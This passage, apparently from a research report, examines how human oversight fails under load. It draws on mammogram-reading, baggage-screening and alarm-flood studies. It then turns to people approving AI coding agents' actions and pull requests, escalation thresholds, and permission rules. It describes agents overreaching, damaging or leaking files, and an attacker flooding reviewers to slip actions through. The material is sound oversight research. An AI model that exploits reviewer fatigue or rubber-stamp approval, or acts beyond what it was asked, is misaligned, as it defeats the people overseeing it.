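The calculations above treat U as fixed, but an organisation under pressure can sometimes raise it. *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (Woods, 2016) uses "graceful extensibility" to mean a system's ability to extend its capacity to adapt when surprises push it to its limits. An emergency department shows this ability when it reorganises its staff and rooms after a mass-casualty event. Unlike graceful degradation, graceful extensibility adds capacity, so protection declines less or not at all.

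Woods, an engineer at Ohio State University, argues that every system has finite resources and will eventually meet events outside its normal range. He therefore recommends measuring how much of a system's capacity is in use and comparing the remainder with what current and future events will require. Performance alone can be misleading, because a system may perform well while it uses up its reserve.

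In *Basic Patterns in How Adaptive Systems Fail*, Woods and Branlat call the resulting failure decompensation. A system compensates for a growing disturbance until it has no capacity left to respond, and then its performance can collapse quickly. The earlier equation can show this pattern. Suppose a disturbance starts at zero and grows by 1 every hour, while an ideal controller cancels as much of it as it can, again up to a maximum of 10.

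| Hour | Correction in use | Error if errors feed on themselves (a = 0.5) | Error if errors persist (a = 0) | Error if errors fade (a = −0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 | 100% | 2.9 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 14 | 100% | 17.6 | 8 | 4.5 |
| 16 | 100% | 64.3 | 18 | 8.2 |

In every case, someone watching only the error would see perfect control for ten hours, while the correction in use climbed steadily from zero to its maximum. What happens after that depends on a. If errors compound and the disturbance vanishes at hour 14, full correction can still bring the error back down, because 17.6 is below the limit of 20. If the disturbance vanishes at hour 16, full correction is no longer enough.

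Stein's account of the Chernobyl nuclear accident in April 1986 describes a similar sequence, although he doesn't use Woods's term. The reactor was unstable at low power. Operators held it at a steady 200 megawatts for a time, but only by continuing to withdraw control rods, which slow the reaction. Six to eight rods remained in the core, although the rules required at least 30. When the reaction began to accelerate, the control system inserted all the rods available to it at maximum speed, but this was too little and too slow. The operators had also disabled automatic shutdown circuits that Stein believes could have saved the plant, so saturation was not the only cause.

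The evidence for Woods's theory is weaker than that for the control results. Woods writes that the key evidence comes from case studies, including some of intensive care, emergency departments and military history. He presents the theory as ten "proto-theorems", general statements about adaptive systems that are not proved from equations.

Moerman, Schraagen and colleagues (2021), in *Graceful extensibility in asset management*, describe their study as a first attempt to assess the theory. They examined the Fyra V250, a high-speed train for the line between Amsterdam and Brussels, which its operators withdrew less than six weeks after it entered service in December 2012. They coded 430 items from reports, memos and videos, and compared the most relevant 176 with the theory's ten statements. Most of the predicted patterns appeared in the data. But they studied only one project, which they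 chose because it had failed, so the study can't show whether successful projects have the same patterns, or how often a system that has used up its reserve then collapses.

### How far the comparison with oversight holds

The U/a limit is a theorem about an equation, and applying it to oversight is an analogy that depends mainly on whether missed errors cause more errors.

Faults can produce more faults when agents build on one another's work. Suppose that each uncorrected fault in a large program leads to 0.05 new faults a day, and that reviewers can find and fix at most 10 a day. The limit is then 200 faults. If there are 190, the reviewers can clear them all in about 60 days, but if there are 210, the number grows to about 400 in the same time. If the agents also introduce six unrelated faults a day, the limit drops to 80. Retries can also make a backlog feed its own growth, since unanswered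 requests produce more requests.

The comparison is weak when each item is independent. If a safety classifier misses a harmful request from one user, the next user's request doesn't usually become more dangerous. A reviewer who can check 20 of every 22 unrelated actions misses 9% of them on the first day and 9% a month later. Past misses may still do serious harm, but they don't reduce the reviewer's ability to catch the next one. Some errors fall between these cases because they persist without multiplying. When faulty training environments appear faster than engineers fix them, for example, their number grows like an ordinary backlog.

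People can often stop the agents they oversee, an option a pilot lacks with an aircraft in flight. If the reviewers with 210 faults pause all work on the program, the faults stop multiplying, and the reviewers can fix them in 21 days at 10 a day. The pause helps only if it stops the process that creates new faults, so pausing one agent while others keep building on its code would not be enough.

Capacity is also less stable for people than for machines. An actuator's maximum output is roughly constant, whereas a tired reviewer may find fewer faults just when there are more to find. If the reviewers' capacity drops from 10 faults a day to eight, the limit falls from 200 faults to 160. If a team had been slowly reducing a total of 190 faults, that total would then start to rise, although neither the agents nor the program had changed.

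## How workload affects the accuracy of human reviewers

Reviewers may miss more because they are tired, because they hurry, because harmful items are rare, or because too many alarms arrive at once. People often call all of this "reviewer fatigue", but the causes need different remedies. For example, adding a second reviewer relieves hurry but doesn't make harmful items any more common. Most of the evidence comes from cancer screening, airport security and industrial control rooms, where researchers have studied these problems for decades.

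### Time on task

Psychologists call a decline in detection over a long watch the vigilance decrement. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea to radar operators in the Second World War, who detected fewer submarines after about 30 minutes and fewer aircraft after about 45. The psychologist Norman Mackworth then tested the effect by having Royal Air Force observers watch a clock hand for two hours. The hand normally moved one position at a time, and the observers had to spot occasional jumps of two. Their performance dropped after half an hour, and Mackworth recommended limiting such shifts to 30 minutes. For similar reasons, European aviation rules give baggage screeners a break every 20 to 30 minutes, and guidance for cervical screening in England called for one every 10 to 15.

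A very large trial in English breast screening found no such decline. Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, studied 360 readers, the specialists who examine breast X-rays (mammograms), at 46 screening centres. Two readers check each woman's mammograms, usually in batches of about 35 women. If readers tire during a batch and both follow the same order, they are least alert for the same women. The researchers therefore had the two readers work in opposite orders on a random half of the batches, so that a cancer late in one reader's batch would come early in the other's.

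The trial covered 1,194,147 women. Readers found cancer in 0.88% of the women (5,272 cancers) when they worked in opposite orders and in 0.87% (5,212 cancers) when they used the same order. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.02 to 0.04 percentage points. This excludes the gain of 0.05 points, or one extra cancer per 2,000 women, that the researchers had hoped for based on earlier records.

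The remedy could have failed even if readers did become less alert, so the researchers also compared positions within a batch. The first reader's odds of finding a cancer were almost identical at the first case and the fortieth. The share of women whom that reader wanted to recall for more tests fell from 6.4% to 4.6%, which means readers raised fewer false alarms as the batch went on.

The researchers made this comparison after seeing the main results, and they did not record readers' working hours or breaks. At 30 of the 46 centres, the second reader could see the first reader's decision, although the result was the same at the other 16. A more serious limitation is that a batch of 40 takes only 20 to 30 minutes, about as long as the vigilance decrement takes to develop in laboratories.

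The 2024 analysis dealt with this limitation by combining batches when the reader took no break of 20 minutes or more between them. It followed readers through up to 200 cases, which took most of them over two hours, and counted both the cancers they caught and those that came to light in the three years after screening. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues again found no significant decline in detection. The recall rate fell from 4.7% to 3.2%, and the average time per case fell from 74 seconds to 55. But the result for these long sessions is less precise than the trial's. Compounding their estimate for every five cases over 200 cases gives a 95% interval from a 21% fall in the odds of finding a cancer to a 3% rise, so a moderate decline is still possible.

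A study of Norwegian records covered 148 radiologists who read mammograms from 610,104 women. Over the first 100 cases of a session, the number of cancers found fell by 0.2 per 1,000 women, about 5% of the starting rate, and false alarms fell by 10 per 1,000, or 19%. The study did not include missed cancers and could not rule out that radiologists had put off difficult cases or that women at higher risk tended to come first.

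Both patterns fit an explanation from signal detection theory, which separates a reviewer's ability to tell harmful items from harmless ones from the amount of evidence the reviewer wants before raising an alarm. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that readers demand more evidence as a session goes on, while their ability stays the same. How much this reduces their accuracy depends on how much evidence they demanded at the start. The two hypothetical reviewers in the table have equal ability and raise their thresholds for an alarm by the same amount.

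| Reviewer | Detection rate before | Detection rate after | False alarm rate before | False alarm rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very cautious | 98% | 93% | 50% | 31% |
| Less cautious | 84% | 69% | 16% | 7% |

(The figures assume that suspiciousness follows a bell curve, that harmful items average two standard deviations above harmless ones, and that the threshold rises by half a standard deviation.)

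If English readers start out very cautious, their growing reluctance to recall patients would remove many false alarms and few correct recalls. Breaks partly reverse this change. The recall rate restarted at about 4.7% after a short break and at 5% after at least eight hours away. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends rotating the people who oversee AI agents to protect their attention, but in English breast screening, more frequent breaks would probably have added false alarms without finding many more cancers.

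Mammogram readers may have done better than radar operators for several reasons. A mammogram stays on the screen until the reader has decided, whereas a radar signal can vanish. Readers also choose their own pace and breaks, and they know that a real patient depends on the answer. A study of 22 airport baggage screeners suggests that pace matters. Those who worked for up to an hour, stopping when they chose, detected as many test threats as those who stopped after 20 minutes. But performance declined over time when bags arrived at a high rate, so long sessions may do little harm when reviewers have spare capacity and more harm when they are overloaded.

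Findings from two hours of reading mammograms don't show how accuracy changes during very long shifts. *Fatigue in radiology*, a review, reports that Ruutiainen and colleagues checked 8,062 examinations by ten trainee radiologists who had worked more than ten hours in a row. Senior doctors' final reports differed in a major way from the trainees' first readings in 2% of cases from the last two hours of the shift, compared with 1% earlier.

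### Hurried checking

When a queue grows, reviewers may shorten each check to keep up. *Fatigue in radiology* describes a study of 2.9 million examinations by Hanna and colleagues, which linked both longer shifts and higher volumes to more major discrepancies. With a sample that large, chance is an unlikely explanation. But the researchers used past records, so they could not control which cases arrived on busy days, and the effects of tiredness and hurry are hard to separate when a long shift also has many cases.

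Reading speed is hard to measure from hospital records, which show when a radiologist finished a report but not how long they looked at the scan. *Computed tomographic colonography*, a study of bowel scans read by seven radiologists at two centres, estimated reading time from the gap between one completed report and the next. It discarded implausibly long and short gaps, but the remaining gaps still included time spent looking for problems outside the bowel.

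The breast-screening records are more precise because the software stored the time of every decision. Readers in England became 25% faster over 200 cases with no significant loss of detection. One reason may be that experts get useful information from their first glance at an image, sometimes within a quarter of a second, and can use it to guide the rest of their search. If so, the later seconds of a check add less than the early ones, as Bartolucci and Vivo assume in their model.

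In the earlier example based on that model, cutting the three-minute check by a quarter would lower the detection rate from 95% to about 89%, a relative loss of 6%. The interval for long sessions in the English results includes a loss of that size, so those results neither confirm it nor rule it out.

Norwegian radiologists spent less time on each case than English readers, and they too sped up during a session. In the Norwegian researchers' model, faster reading accounted for 17% of the fall in cancers found. Hurrying may therefore reduce accuracy more when reviewers have less time for each case, although the two countries also differ in their patients and in how often they screen them.

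Neither group had to hurry on every case. Readers who choose to go faster can still slow down for a difficult image, and they probably save time on the easy ones. A reviewer with a fixed two minutes per item can't do this, so the English result is weak evidence that people can safely work 25% faster when someone else sets the pace.

### Rare targets

People miss more targets when targets seldom appear. Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated this prevalence effect in 2005 with an artificial baggage-screening task. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025), searchers in that study missed 7% of targets when 50% of images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. If reviewers missed harmful actions at the same rates, they would miss, on average, fewer than one of 10 harmful actions in a set of 20, but three of 10 in a set of 1,000.

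Later experiments found the same effect with simple shapes, letters, moving images, skin lesions and mammograms. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in at most 10% of images. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) cites evidence that the effect also occurs in trained radiologists, American airport security officers, and drivers, who are less likely to notice road hazards when hazards become rare. Real targets can be rarer than those in the experiments. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* gives a rate of three or four cancers per 1,000 women for breast screening in North America.

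The main explanation is that when most images contain no target, people learn to stop searching too soon, and they often answer "absent" without having looked at a target that is there. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* reports that radiologists never look directly at the area around more than a third of the cancers they miss. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a second explanation, which is that people who press the "absent" key hundreds of times in a row may start to press it out of habit before they have finished deciding. An approval button could encourage the same habit.

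Researchers have had little success in reducing misses of rare targets. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven changes to the task, including having people search in pairs and forcing them to answer more slowly. Detection improved only when they inserted short bursts in which targets were common and searchers learned whether each answer was right, but this also raised false alarms. Because answering more slowly did not help, rarity seems to cause misses that extra time alone won't prevent.

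Other attempts to reduce the effect have given mixed results. Showing searchers where they had looked did not improve their performance. In a breast-screening task, inserting extra test cases ("catch trials") did no better than having two people screen each case. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when the researchers gave unequal rewards for different targets, but rarity still had a stronger influence than reward. The two studies from 2025 and 2026 reduced the effect, one with motivation and false feedback, the other by adding probe trials. Laboratory results don't show whether professionals would keep such gains over months of work.

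The rarity of harmful actions also complicates the test of whether the same check would have caught the same item on a quiet day. A reviewer who sees one harmful action in 10,000 may miss it even with plenty of time, and a lighter load with the same proportion of harmful actions would not help. Extra load does contribute to misses when it lowers that proportion. If an escalation rule sends reviewers many more harmless actions and few more harmful ones, each harmful action becomes harder to catch, even if the organisation hires enough people to keep the time per action constant.

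### Alarm floods

In a control room, one fault can set off many alarms at once. HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* reports that staff at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, faced "a barrage of alarms for five hours" before an explosion and fires there on 24 July 1994.

In 1998 Britain's Health and Safety Executive published a review of alarm systems in the chemical and power industries. A year later the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA) published a guide to designing them, now in its fourth edition. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* gives the guide's two best-known limits, which are an average of no more than one alarm every ten minutes in steady operation and fewer than ten alarms in the first ten minutes after a major upset. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) explains that the steady rate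 is based on the average time an operator needs to assess an alarm, act on it and see the plant respond, about ten minutes.

The same guidance defines an alarm flood as a rate higher than the operator can effectively manage, for example more than ten alarms in ten minutes. The flood ends only when the rate drops below five in ten minutes, so an operator is still in a flood if the rate falls from 12 to eight.

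Many plants have far exceeded the alarm rates that EEMUA recommends. The Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011) compares these recommendations with rates that the company Matrikon recorded in several industries.

| | Recommended | Oil and gas | Petrochemicals | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per day | 144 | 1,200 | 1,500 | 2,000 |
| Peak alarms in ten minutes | 10 | 220 | 180 | 350 |

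Experiments suggest that performance drops sharply somewhere above ten alarms in ten minutes. In *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards for liquid pipeline control room*, Uhack (2010) tested people on a simulated pipeline at Louisiana State University. The participants were more than 30 students trained on the simulator, according to Automation World's *Consortium Reports New Findings on Alarm Rates*. The researchers measured how quickly they acknowledged each alarm, how soon they acted and whether they acted correctly. Control Design's *How to Build a Better Operator* reports that performance was flat at one, two, five and ten alarms in ten minutes. At 20, alarms began to queue, and Uhack found a severe drop in performance.

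A simple queue can produce this pattern. Suppose each alarm takes 40 seconds to handle and alarms arrive at even intervals. If ten arrive in ten minutes, they come 60 seconds apart and none has to wait. If 20 arrive, they come 30 seconds apart, so each waits ten seconds longer than the one before, and the twentieth waits more than three minutes. The operator works just as well at the higher rate but responds late because the alarms have to wait.

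The experiment did not test any rate between ten and 20 alarms in ten minutes, so it can't show exactly where the drop begins or how steep it is. A follow-up described in *Performance of control room operators in alarm management* (2011) found a higher limit. Pipeline operators worked through one-hour scenarios with 15 to 30 alarms every ten minutes, and according to Control Design, their performance worsened only slightly until the rate reached 30, when alarms began to queue more heavily. At 20 alarms in ten minutes, participants did better when the screen grouped alarms by category than when it listed them in order of time. Capacity therefore depends on the operator, the task and the screen, and the researchers' advice to stay below one alarm a minute leaves a margin for differences in all three.

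The Energy Institute warns that in a real emergency, operators who face as few as ten alarms a minute will quickly abandon the alarm list and look for the fault by other means. This failure would be abrupt, because operators would then miss the important alarms along with the trivial ones. The Institute doesn't cite an experiment for the figure, which is ten times the rate that defines an alarm flood.

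Operators can also stop trusting alarms at much lower rates. After years of irrelevant alarms, they can start to ignore them even when they have time to respond. Before explosions killed two people at a gas plant in Longford, Australia, on 25 September 1998, operators there routinely ignored alarms that came in at 300 to 400 a day. That is two or three every ten minutes, far below a flood, although the plant also had an incident with 8,500 alarms, about 12 a minute.

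Irrelevant alarms often come from a few sources. At one petrochemical plant, nine alarms accounted for 85% of alarm activity, and one went off 921 times in a week. The company removed a quarter of its alarms and changed another 15%, which cut the average alarm rate by 26%.

### Gradual declines and thresholds

Experiments on alarm floods provide the clearest evidence of a threshold. Performance stayed flat as the alarm rate increased tenfold, then fell when the rate was doubled from there. The exact limit varied, but in each experiment performance began to fall when alarms arrived faster than people could clear them.

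Accuracy seems to fall more gradually when reviewers are hurried or targets are rare, but the evidence can't rule out sudden drops. Comparing misses when targets appear in 50% and 1% of images doesn't show how misses increase between those two rates. Hurrying probably reduces accuracy only slightly while reviewers have time to spare, and more as the time per item approaches the minimum they need to understand it.

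The effect of time on task depends most on the setting. Someone who reads stored transcripts of an AI agent's work at their own pace is like a mammogram reader, while someone who watches a live feed of agents' actions is closer to a radar operator. Overload can make the first job more like the second. Once a queue has filled up and decisions have deadlines, the reviewer can no longer choose when to slow down or take a break, two freedoms that may have protected the English readers from a decline.

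## People approving the actions of AI agents

Someone who approves an AI agent's actions one by one works under several of the conditions that cause people to miss problems in airports and control rooms. Harmful actions are rare, so approval is nearly always the right answer, and the agent sets the pace. The reviewer is often also the user, who wants the task finished.

### The approval gate

An agent acts through tool calls, which are requests to do things such as edit a file or run a command. The program that runs the agent, called its harness, checks each call against a set of rules, and in some products a second model also judges it. The harness then runs the call, blocks it, or pauses to ask the user whether to allow it.

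An agent's permission rules determine how many requests reach the user. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) compared six coding agents. Claude Code, Gemini CLI and VS Code Copilot asked before changing a file in the user's project, while Codex CLI, OpenCode and Cursor did not. For shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), five of the six had built-in rules, ranging from 10 in OpenCode to about 150 in Claude Code. These rules match the text of a command rather than its effect, so a harmful command can run without a prompt.

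Claude Code originally asked users to approve every file change and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic has since made auto mode, which relies on a classifier instead, the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announces the change and contains the most detailed published figures on how people respond to approval prompts.

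### How often people approve, and how often they turn prompts off

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts (93% in Anthropic's earlier post) but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. People may pay more attention to plans, or they may find more to disagree with in a plan than in a single command.

Many users remove some or all of the prompts. As of June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking, and many of these rules cover any Python script. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks off. Experienced users approve everything automatically more often than new users do. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users do so in about 20% of sessions, and Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*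 reports over 40% by a user's 750th session. Both draw on an Anthropic study of agent autonomy. Part of the increase could come from cautious users giving up the tool sooner.

Anthropic also directly measured how often people block dangerous commands. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. They blocked the command 13.6% of the time. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

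The drop from 17% to 5% is consistent with approval fatigue, although the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been those who already clicked fastest. But fatigue explains only a small part of the misses, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. They weren't working on their own projects, and each saw only one dangerous command, so they had little reason to look for it.

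Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers blocked only six that auto mode would have allowed, so having them check commands as well would have added almost nothing. Anthropic published the comparison to justify its new default. Auto mode does worse on harder cases. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test on deliberately ambiguous tasks, found that auto mode missed a considerably higher share than the 17% Anthropic had reported for real cases of overreach.

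Zhong and colleagues analysed 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, of agents damaging or leaking files. They judged that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, actions ran under automatic approval. In 31, including some of the same 80, the prompt gave the user too little information, for instance by naming a set-up script without showing what it would do. More time would not have helped a user who saw only the script's name. The reports can't show how often approval works, because people post about accidents and not about the prompts that prevented one.

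### Reviewers who approve more with experience

Coding agents also submit pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared codebase. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined whether people scrutinise agents' pull requests less as they review more of them. The dataset covered public GitHub projects with at least 100 stars and included 400 people who had each reviewed ten or more pull requests from agents. These people wrote 11,429 reviews over about seven months in 2025. The study compared each person's early reviews with their late ones.

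| Measure | Early | Late | Periods compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approve the change | 27.9% | 42.4% | First and last tenth |
| Reviews that request changes | 11.2% | 5.6% | First and last tenth |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 | First and last tenth |
| Median time from submission to review | 3.9 hours | 13.5 hours | First and second half |

Most reviews that weren't approvals left comments without a verdict, so a 42.4% approval rate doesn't mean that reviewers rejected the rest. The approval rate rose less between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, from 30.1% to 36.8%. About 52% of reviewers came to approve more often, and 28% less often.

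Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is habituation under a growing workload. After many uneventful reviews, people start approving by reflex, while requests wait longer. The time to review includes waiting, so an increase from 3.9 to 13.5 hours doesn't mean that anyone read more slowly. The increase could result from a queue near capacity, reviewers putting routine requests aside, or agents submitting more of their work overnight.

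The main rival explanation is that the agents' code improved. Companies updated all four of the main agents during 2025, and better code deserves more approvals. Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality, so they looked for indirect evidence:

- **Size.** The median pull request did not get smaller, so reviewers weren't simply approving shorter changes. Code can improve without getting shorter, though.
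- **Experience and date.** When the researchers estimated the effects of experience and calendar date together, approval rose with experience for 65% of reviewers and with date for only 46%. This favours habituation. But each person's experience and the date advance together, and half the reviewers contributed 17 reviews or fewer, which is little data for separating the two.
- **Several agents.** People who reviewed more than one agent became more approving of Copilot, Devin and Codex by similar amounts, about nine or ten percentage points. One agent's progress can't explain that, but all three could have improved at once.
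- **Human code.** In January, reviewers approved human pull requests more often than agents' (37.8% against 30.7%). By June, they approved agents' more often by about ten points, because approvals of human code had fallen to 29.1%. Reviewers were therefore not becoming lenient about everything.

The comparison with human-written code fits two explanations equally well, that the agents improved or that people became habituated to them. It also counts against simple tiredness, which should have made the same people less careful with human-written code too.

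Yu and colleagues give particular weight to the decline in comments. Reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most, and the researchers argue that someone who had merely learned to trust the agents would have kept inspecting just as closely. This argument is weak because comments show which problems a reviewer reported, rather than how closely they inspected the code. Better code gives reviewers less to criticise, and approvals probably carry fewer comments than other reviews. The study shows that reviewers approve more and write less as they gain experience. Testing whether they also miss more faults would require planting known ones early and late in their work, much as Anthropic did with its testers.

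### Twice the code and no more reverts

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides a longer record of what happens when AI multiplies the code that people must review. It followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests each engineer completed. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3, and by the end of the study the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-written.

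The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew 1.5 times, which doubled the load on each reviewer. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share that received a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%, while approvals without comment stayed at about 50%. AI review expanded from about 19% of pull requests to 84%.

These percentages understate the change because the total number of pull requests had tripled. By a rough calculation, the number that no person reviewed grew ninefold, while the number with a written human comment grew about 1.7 times, only slightly faster than the number of reviewers. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but their approvals without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed capacity for careful review, with pull requests beyond it either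 approved without comment or not reviewed by any person.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects at 224 organisations and found that a second person reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use, a rate that held steady from early 2024. Among the contributors who automated most heavily, whom the paper calls "fleet operators", the rate fell from about 50% to below 30%. The review rate for all AI-written pull requests was usually about eight percentage points lower than for others, but this gap disappears when results are weighted by contributor. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by people with AI help closed without explicit review.

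Yet at the company He and colleagues studied, bad code did not visibly increase when changes got less review. The share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change, usually because it had caused a problem, fell slightly. In the one or two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were also no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature.

These results are good evidence against a sudden, large increase in broken code. People quickly notice a change that stops the product working, and reverting it is often the fastest fix. If the skipped reviews had been catching many such changes, reverts should have risen. Perhaps the automated reviewers caught the faults instead, the agents made fewer of them, or the old reviews had never caught many.

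Reverts are a much weaker measure of other kinds of harm. A revert happens only if someone notices the problem, traces it to a particular change and decides to undo that change rather than patch it. An undiscovered security hole produces no revert, and neither does working code that nobody in the company understands. Overworked staff may also find fewer of the faults that exist. He and colleagues warn that reverts and follow-up fixes miss defects, incidents and the cost of maintaining the code.

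Rare harm would barely change the revert rate, even if people eventually found all of it. Suppose the company reverts 1% of its changes and one change in 10,000 contains a serious hidden flaw. If thinner review doubled the number of these flaws and developers reverted every extra one, the revert rate would rise from 1% to 1.01%.

The two studies of pull requests don't contradict each other. Yu and colleagues found fewer comments per review, and He and colleagues found that a smaller share of pull requests received a written human comment. Neither study measured how many harmful changes reviewers let through. The studies differ on whether AI authorship itself lowers scrutiny. At the company, AI-written pull requests received about 9% more human comments than other pull requests of similar size by the same developer, and took about 20% longer from first review to completion. Scrutiny there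 seems to have fallen because there was more to review overall.

### A model in which more review is less safe

If each review uses up attention, sending more actions to a person can reduce safety. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, built a simple model of this effect. A reviewer's reliability, meaning the chance of catching a dangerous action, depends on the number of actions ℓ that the reviewer has already handled:

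r(ℓ) = max(r_min, 1 − slope × max(0, ℓ − C))

C is the number of reviews the person can do before tiring. Turan sets the slope at 0.02 and r_min, the lowest possible reliability, at 0.2. With C = 25, the reviewer catches everything up to the 25th action. Reliability then falls by two percentage points with each further action, to 50% at the 50th and the floor of 20% at the 65th.

Turan applied the formula to 125 agent actions, chosen to be hard to judge. An AI model gave each action a risk score, and the system escalated every action above a set threshold to the simulated reviewer. If the threshold is high, the system can run a dangerous action without asking, but if it is low, a reviewer worn out by harmless requests may approve one. Safety therefore rises at first and then falls as the system escalates more actions.

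| Reviews before tiring (C) | Safest share to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The best share of actions to escalate is higher when C is 50, because a fresher reviewer can usefully handle more. In all three cases, escalating every action lets through at least 13 percentage points more of the dangerous actions than escalating the best share does.

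The result depends on the risk scores as well as on fatigue, because asking less often helps only when the system is good at choosing which actions to leave out. If C = 25 and dangerous actions are spread evenly through the queue, a reviewer who sees all 125 actions catches about 49% of the dangerous ones. A reviewer who sees only 80 has an average reliability of about 65%, so the smaller queue is safer only if it contains more than about three-quarters of the dangerous actions. If the system picked the 80 at random, the queue would contain 64% of the dangerous actions and the reviewer would catch about 41% of the total. Reviewing everything would be better in that case because reliability never falls below 20%, so each extra review still has some chance of catching a dangerous action.

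Turan assumed the reliability curve and simulated the reviewers, and describes the inverted U as a direct consequence of those assumptions. Real reviewers also make mistakes when fresh, as Anthropic's testers did, and they can recover during a break, which the formula doesn't allow. The English mammogram readers showed no clear loss of detection after 200 cases, far more than any value of C in the table. The labels are also open to dispute, because Turan alone decided which actions counted as dangerous. When three simulated reviewers judged the same 125 actions, a cautious one called 45 safe and a pragmatic one called 87 safe.

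In the same model, an attacker can deliberately create the excess load, so the escalation threshold affects security as well as convenience.

### Better prompts and standing rules

Two experiments in 2026 tested whether different designs would help people make better decisions. One gave people more information in each prompt, and the other let them set rules in advance so that they would see fewer prompts.

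Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, studied actions that look harmless unless you know what came before. For example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, and the agent later asks to send the auditor a file. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, but the agent built the file from the raw invoices. The researchers gave 80 volunteers 12 decisions each, half of them about unsafe requests, using one of four designs. The fullest design shows the user's original instruction, the exact action and the relevant history, along with one sentence about the combined effect.

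| Prompt | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, user's instruction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts, and the benefit of organising them is uncertain. After statistical adjustment, the organised prompt reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the full log, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. Organising the facts did not help when the danger depended on a chain of several earlier steps. Participants approved seven of 30 such requests with each design.

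Better prompts also take longer to answer. At the median times in the table, a person could answer about 220 short prompts an hour but only 108 organised ones. If requests beyond that capacity ran without review and accuracy held steady, the short prompt would catch more unsafe requests than the organised one once more than about 180 requests arrived each hour. The experiment shows what people can do with better information when they have time to use it. Its twelve decisions were too few to produce much fatigue, and half of its requests were unsafe, which is not true of real use.

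Standing rules are meant to save the time people spend approving an agent's actions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested such rules with 113 people who did not work in software. Each participant supervised an agent through the same simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. One group reviewed every action. In a second group, a model let some actions run and passed the rest to the participant. A third group wrote rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

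The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9 but made protection worse. Rule-writers blocked only 40% of the overreaching actions, compared with about 60% for people asked to approve each action and 54% for the group with the model. After correction for multiple comparisons, the rule-writers' result was still significantly different from that of people asked to approve each action, but not from that of the group with the model. The rules also didn't reliably save time once Yan counted the minutes spent writing them.

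Participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which left the decision for later, and they then approved 67% of the overreaching actions they saw. The group that was asked to approve every action let through 40%. All the private-data actions in the simulation were overreach, so a "never" rule would have blocked them without blocking anything legitimate, but only ten of 35 people chose it. Keeping the choice open was reasonable, because participants didn't know in advance what the agent would try.

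This result doesn't fit well with the idea that fewer prompts make people more careful, since the rule-writers saw fewer and approved a larger share. Yan can't say why, partly because the rule-writers saw only the actions their own rules sent them. The session was short and had no real consequences, so it doesn't test whether fewer prompts would help someone who faces hundreds in a day. Participants in all three groups reported a strong sense of control, including those who had blocked the least.

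### Whether overseeing wears down the overseer

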